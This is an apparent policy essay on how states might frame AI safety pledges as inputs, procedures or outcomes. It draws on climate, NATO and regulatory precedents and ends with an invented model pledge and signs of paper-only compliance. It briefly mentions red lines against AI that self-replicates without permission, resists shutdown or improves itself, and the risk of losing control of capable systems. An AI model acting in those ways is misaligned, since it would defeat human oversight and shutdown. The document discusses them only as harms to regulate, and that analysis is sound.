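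Economists can at least check claims about the burden of climate pledges against one another. Pizer, Tavoni and colleagues, in *Economic tools to promote transparency and comparability in the Paris Agreement*, ran countries' pledges through four separate models. Nothing as mature exists for limits on AI, where the burden on a leading state also depends on whether its rival complies. The leading state may keep its lead if both comply, but may lose it if it complies alone.

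Measuring effort by cost also favours states that spend wastefully. Germany's subsidies for solar power cost more than €500 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in 2010, compared with €62 for wind. The solar subsidies would therefore count as the greater effort per tonne, partly because they were less effective. A safety institute that paid twice the going rate for computing time would likewise appear more committed than one that bought the same amount at the normal price.

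The remaining option is to let other states or their experts judge. The International Monetary Fund regularly reviews its members' economic policies, and the World Trade Organization reviews its members' trade policies, with the largest traders reviewed most often. This works only if reviewers know enough and are willing to criticise. B's experts would need access to A's models, and A and C might hold back criticism of each other to avoid harsh reviews in return. The nuclear safety reviews show that this kind of review can produce mild results.

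Peer judgement is still the best of the three for now, because it can use rough estimates of risk and cost without treating them as exact. It needs a permanent expert staff, published reasons and data. To get such data for climate policy, New Zealand proposed in 2014 that countries choose their own pledges but have a binding duty to supply the information needed to compare them.

Reviewers of the three invented states could then publish all four measures of spending and their opinion. They might find that A is giving up the most but spends little for its size, and that B spends generously but should lend its testers to the others. They might also refuse to give C credit for its tests until outsiders can watch them.

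## Choosing a form and combining forms

Economists and lawyers debated whether to promise effort or results long before anyone drafted a pledge on AI. Many of their conclusions apply to AI, but some depend on conditions that AI doesn't meet.

### Promising only what a state controls

Schelling criticised the Kyoto Protocol in *What Makes Greenhouse Sense?* (2005) because its members had promised emissions levels a decade or more ahead. Until close to the deadline, nobody could tell which countries were on course. The governments were also partly guessing which policies would produce the promised cuts. A government that promises an action at least knows what it has to do, and its partners can see whether it does it.

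Schelling's model was NATO in the early 1950s, whose members promised to raise troops, buy weapons and accept a shared command. It was possible to count the Dutch army's soldiers and weapons, but not to measure how much they added to deterrence. Members shared out the burden by a method they had learned under the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe. Each government submitted detailed accounts, and officials from the other governments questioned it closely about them. They never found a formula, but once they were close to agreement, two or three trusted people proposed a division and everyone accepted it. The only penalty for breaking a commitment was diplomatic argument, yet Schelling judged that members generally kept theirs.

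The argument applies well to the risk of an AI disaster, because a prevented attack leaves as little trace as successful deterrence. But NATO had advantages that AI negotiators lack. Armies knew roughly what a division of troops could do, whereas nobody knows how much a month of testing reduces the risk from a model. The United States was also paying part of the cost and insisting on agreement, while in 2026 it has pressed other governments not to build new AI institutions. NATO's later spending target also shows that states can come to treat a visible number as the goal.

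Schelling also counted abstaining as an action. For example, members of the World Trade Organization promise to limit their tariffs, but do not promise any particular level of imports. Although a cap on the size of training runs is an outcome pledge, forbidding runs above the cap is an action by the same reasoning, because a government can stop a run on its own territory. His objection to outcome pledges is much stronger against a promise to keep risk below a stated level, which depends on consequences no government can control precisely.

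### The case for red lines

In September 2025 a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its examples included AI control of nuclear launches, systems that copy themselves without permission and systems that people cannot immediately shut down. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers, defended the Call as a demand for enforceable prohibitions, which he contrasted with only asking companies to run tests.

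The concern is that everyone can keep a process pledge while the danger grows. Suppose a developer releases five models in a row, each better at cyberattacks than the last, and tests every one and publishes the results. It has fully complied with a pledge to test and publish, because the pledge didn't require it to stop.

Aguirre (2026) made a similar case in *Statement* on 24 September 2026, three days after Finland's president published the joint statement by national leaders on controlling frontier AI. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted governments to halt the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself. Companies would need one licence to develop a model and another to release it, and countries would shut out any that failed to meet basic safety requirements. A country with no AI developers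 of its own could also shut them out.

Critics objected that many of the proposed lines were unclear. Models may already help with weapons of mass destruction, and the ability to self-replicate improves gradually, so there is no obvious place to draw a line. Segerie replied that a line can be arbitrary and still be useful. Nuclear regulators could have made their limit of 1 in 10,000 ten times higher or lower, but having a limit mattered more than its exact value. A technical body could turn each prohibition into tests and update them.

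That answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it doesn't solve the problem of measurement, because nobody can calculate a model's risk from its parts as engineers can for a reactor. Even with a precise threshold, developers may find out too late that they have crossed it. OpenAI's safety framework has defined self-improvement partly as producing each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keeping up that pace for several months. A developer that waited three months to be sure would already have gone through about three generations. The framework also includes an earlier warning sign, an AI that is a better researcher than any human, but that is harder to measure.

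Schelling's reasoning and the red-lines argument can both support a limit that a state can measure and enforce. They conflict over AI abilities that nobody can measure well. It may be impossible to check whether a state is complying with a ban on such an ability, but a state may also find it easy to keep a pledge to follow a procedure without making anyone safer.

### Matching the rule to the problem

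Coglianese and Lazer compared three kinds of rule that apply at different stages of a firm's work. Management rules apply to planning, technology rules to operations and performance rules to results. Which kind works best depends on how much it costs to measure results and how much the regulated firms differ.

| | Firms are alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Performance or technology rules | Performance rules |
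| Results are costly to measure | Technology rules | Management rules |

Frontier AI mostly belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. Coglianese and Crum reach the same conclusion but make an exception for AI with a narrow purpose, such as a car's AI braking system, which can be given the same test as any other brakes. They also show how a fixed rule can fail. A ban on using racial data won't stop a model from discriminating if it can learn to do so from postcodes.

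A good proxy can move a problem into the top row. Regulators can calculate a power station's carbon emissions from its fuel, so they don't need to measure them at the chimney. Computing power was once a fairly good proxy for a model's capability, but the link has weakened as training methods have improved.

Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a duty to fix problems can discourage firms from looking for them. In one of their examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that studying its own processes will save it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will do it if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the average value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm won't do the study. An AI developer that must fix every danger it finds, but may decide how hard to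 search, has the same incentive not to look. A testing pledge therefore has to set a minimum standard for the search as well as for the repair.

Requiring an organization to look for improvements is sometimes enough to get it to make them. Massachusetts required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of the factories said they had carried out at least some of the projects, which could often save them money. An AI company also gains by fixing faults that annoy its customers, but it gains less by fixing faults that would mainly hurt other people, so a duty to search may not be enough for those.

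Management rules also need inspectors who can judge firms' plans. American auditors found in 2002 that food inspectors typically lacked that expertise. If nobody can judge the plans, firms will tend to write ones that minimise their own costs. A state that breaks a pledge usually faces no regulator, so the grid helps in choosing a form but is little help with enforcement between states.

There is less evidence for choosing one kind of rule over another than the grid suggests. In *Performance-Based Regulation*, a summary of a workshop for officials and researchers, Coglianese and Nash (2003) report that they looked for a systematic study comparing performance rules with other kinds and found none. The participants thought performance rules worked best where someone could measure actual results. For rare disasters, firms have to rely on predictions, and one participant warned of "legitimate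 self-delusion" by firms that interpret their own models too favorably. Others noted that detailed technical rules can also hide ignorance, because nobody may have checked how much safety they provide.

### When a pledge counts only part of the work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay someone who has several tasks, only some of which can be measured. In a simple version, the pay is

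w = β + αx

where β is a fixed wage, x is measured performance on one task and α is the bonus for each unit. A second task matters too, but nobody can measure it. If the employee cares only about the total effort, a higher α shifts effort from the second task to the first. The best bonus can then be zero. Their example is paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would draw effort away from curiosity and creative thinking.

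A safety institute could face the same problem. Suppose its ten testers have a total of 2,200 working days a year, and each full test takes 100 days. A pledge of 12 tests leaves 1,000 days for work that the pledge doesn't count, such as looking for dangers that are not yet on the list. A pledge of 20 tests leaves 200 days. A pledge of 24 would need 2,400 days, so the institute would have to drop the uncounted work and also shorten the tests.

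This assumes that the total amount of work is fixed. A government can protect the work that a target doesn't count by hiring more testers whenever it raises the target, and a public target may help the institute win the money to hire them. But ministers like numbers they can announce, so the uncounted work is likely to be cut first when budgets are tight.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found that giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another helps. An institute could do this by giving its testing division a target and its research division a protected budget with no target. They also found that an employer can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one. A government could, for example, bar the institute's staff from promoting the country's AI industry.

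### Principles first, then rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how specific the law on frontier AI should be. A principle might require systems to be "safe and secure", while a rule might require a particular test. Rules are easier to check and cheaper to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and let companies find better methods, but they make it easier to dispute whether a company has complied.

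They recommended detailed rules only where the risk was well understood and it was clear what behaviour would reduce it. They applied questions like these to nine safety practices from a British government list and concluded that reporting duties could already be quite specific, because officials knew what information they needed. Security rules could be moderately specific. They thought rules on testing, capability thresholds and preventing misuse should stay fairly abstract for now, partly because developers knew much more than regulators about how to draw out a model's abilities.

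Overall, they advise starting mostly with principles, watching companies closely and building up regulators' expertise, then adding more rules as good practices emerge. Watching companies closely could include placing some regulators permanently in developers' offices. They list seven assumptions behind this advice, including that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

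The advice was written for a government regulating companies, so it needs adjusting for pledges between governments. A regulator can visit a company and demand an explanation, but a foreign government usually can't. If a state promised only that its AI systems would be "safe and secure", nobody could show that it had broken the promise. A pledge between states should therefore be specific about dates, publication and access, and leave the test methods to experts who can revise them.

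Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that companies' incentives also complicate the choice. A company that puts profit ahead of safety may abuse the freedom a principle gives it, but it may also look for loopholes in a rule, so close oversight matters in both cases.

### Four questions for choosing a form

A drafter can combine these arguments by asking four questions about each harm or activity the pledge is meant to cover.

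1. Can someone measure the result in time to act on it? A count of deaths after a disaster does not qualify, but a reading of computing power during training does.
2. Does the state control the result? It may control what developers do on its territory but have no power over a model released elsewhere.
3. Do experts know which procedures work? They need evidence that a procedure finds or prevents the problem, as well as agreement that it sounds sensible.
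4. Do the states trust one another's reports? If they don't, they need evidence that they can check for themselves.

The first three answers point to a form.

| Result measurable in time | State controls it | Working procedures known | Form favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Outcome pledge |
| Yes | No | Yes | Process pledge, with the result as a shared goal |
| Yes | No | No | Input pledge to find procedures that work, with the result as a shared goal |
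| No | Yes or no | Yes | Process pledge with specific steps |
| No | Yes or no | No | Input pledge for research, and a process pledge to plan, report and revise |

The evidence a pledge needs depends on whether the states trust each other. If they don't, an outcome pledge needs inspectors, a process pledge needs foreign observers or test models with planted flaws, and an input pledge needs audited accounts. If a state refuses all of these, its partners should give it credit only for what they can see from outside.

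A cap on training runs suits an outcome pledge because it passes the first two questions at known data centres, although the United States and China would need inspections to believe each other. Incident reporting suits a process pledge because other industries have long experience with it and several American states have written deadlines into law.

Choosing a form of pledge is harder for AI help with biological weapons. Trials with novices can measure how much a model helps, but good trials may need hundreds of people and take too long. Testing has found weaknesses that developers then fixed, so the procedures work at least partly. That favours a process pledge with a duty to hold back any model that fails. The choice is harder still for loss of control of a very capable system, because nobody can measure the chance well or knows a reliable way to prevent it. The recommendation in the table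 for such cases is research and planning.

Supporters of red lines would reasonably reply that research is a weak response to a danger that might be irreversible. The table doesn't include the severity of the harm, which drafters should also consider. When the worst case is severe enough, a state can add a crude limit on something measurable, such as computing power, and accept that the limit will also block some harmless work.

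The answers vary between countries. A state without AI developers may have to answer "no" to the second question for nearly everything except what it allows into its own market. The answers also change over time, so each pledge needs a date for asking the questions again.

### Ways to combine the forms

A pledge can set a result as the goal and make procedures the duty. American meat regulation works roughly this way. Processing plants must identify where contamination could occur and control it, and the government also sets limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the limits would not be enough by themselves, because inspectors can test only some of the meat and plants sometimes have to ship it before the laboratory results arrive. AI testers face similar problems of small samples and late results. The pledge should also say what happens if states miss the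 goal, since otherwise the goal would have little effect. For instance, states could have six months to revise the procedures.

A trigger clause needs a measurement, a threshold, someone to take the measurement, a deadline, and a duty that governments are willing to carry out. The European Union's rules provide for penalties when a country's budget deficit stays above 3% of national income. Schelling noted that France and Germany both broke the limit in 2004 and nothing happened. The measurement was clear, but the member states' finance ministers decided whether to impose penalties, and they were reluctant to punish two of the largest members. In 2011 the EU changed the procedure for euro countries so that some proposed penalties would take effect unless a large majority of governments voted against them. Even so, the EU set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero in 2016.

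An AI pledge can use a reversed vote, in which a duty applies unless governments agree to lift it. It can also begin with modest duties, such as extra testing, which governments are more likely to enforce than an immediate halt. A good record can also earn lighter duties, as Coglianese and Nash describe regulators using a firm's performance to decide which rules apply to it.

States should set the trigger below the point of danger, because tests are imprecise. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 150, and test scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 points. A trigger at 150 would miss half of the models whose true score is exactly 150, while a trigger at 145 would catch about 95% of them. However, half the models with a true score of 145 would then set off the duty unnecessarily.

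A government can tie its spending pledge to a named procedure instead of promising a total. For example, it can promise to pay for 100 working days of testing for each frontier model. The budget then grows with the number of models, and ministers can't count other spending, such as hospital firewalls, towards it. Research into new dangers needs its own budget line, or the tests will use up all the money.

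States can agree on procedures first and limits later, as they did to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed them to research and sharing information. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase those chemicals out. The negotiators had the advantage that the chemicals could be measured in tonnes and came from a small number of manufacturers. AI negotiators could easily get stuck at the first stage, so the first agreement should include a provisional limit that takes effect on a fixed date unless its members agree on a better one.

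### A model pledge

The following invented pledge contains all three forms. It is for several states that have developers and are willing to accept inspections.

> (1) From 2028, each participating government will pay for at least 20 filled testing posts at its national institute, in addition to the posts filled in 2026. (2) Before anyone releases a covered model in the country, the institute will spend at least 100 working days testing it. Within 30 days of finishing, it will publish the dates, subjects covered and result. A covered model is any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. (3) Nobody in the country, including the armed forces, will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. (4) Each year a foreign institute will secretly plant a flaw in one of the models sent for testing. If the national institute misses it, nobody may release a covered model in the country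 until the institute has found another planted flaw. (5) On 1 January each year, both limits on operations will fall by 65%, unless two-thirds of the participating governments vote to keep them.

| Clause | Form | How other states can check it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | Audited payroll figures and visits to the institute | The government moves testers from another public laboratory and calls them new |
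| 2 | Process | Comparing the institute's notices with release dates | The testers work for 100 days but miss the danger, or the developer releases the model despite a bad result |
| 3 | Outcome | Inspecting data centres and checking how operators use the chips | A developer trains in secret or moves the run abroad |
| 4 | Process, with a trigger | The foreign institute publishes the flaw and whether the testers found it | A friendly institute plants an easy flaw, or ministers ignore the ban on releases |
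| 5 | Outcome, with an automatic change | Reading the new figures and the record of votes | Governments vote every year to keep the old limits |

The 20 new testers could carry out 44 tests a year if each works 220 days, which should be enough for most countries even with frequent model updates. The yearly fall of 65% would roughly offset efficiency gains at the rate researchers measured up to 2023. It applies to both limits because if only the cap fell, it would drop below the level at which testing begins within three years.

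Clause 2 requires a test but deliberately omits what the developer must do if the model fails, because the states might first want to see whether they agree on test results. A stricter version would bar the release until the institute had confirmed a fix.

Clause 4 is more demanding than it looks. An institute that finds 90% of planted flaws has a 41% chance of missing at least one over five years. Governments that sign should expect at least one unpopular pause and decide in advance whether they would enforce it. If they wouldn't, they could replace the ban with a duty to repeat the year's tests with outside help.

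### Signs that a pledge is being met only on paper

Each of the following signs can have an innocent explanation, but several together should prompt other states to ask for evidence.

- Every model passes, and no test ever delays a release. The models may be safe, or the tests may be too easy to find anything.
- The number of tests rises while the working days spent on each one fall. Automation could explain this if the institute can show that its tests still find planted flaws.
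- The test protocol stays the same for a year or more while the models change.
- Several models come in just under the level at which a duty begins. One could be chance, but a cluster suggests that developers are designing around the rule.
- The institute's reports repeat the same sentences about different models and never mention a refusal of access.
- The government announces posts that stay vacant, or spends most of the year's money in the final weeks.
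- Ministers change a definition or a limit soon after learning that a model would exceed it.
- Staff who find serious problems have no way to stop a release, and experienced testers keep leaving.
- The government welcomes visitors but refuses unannounced checks. It may have secrets to protect, in which case it can offer another test that reveals less.
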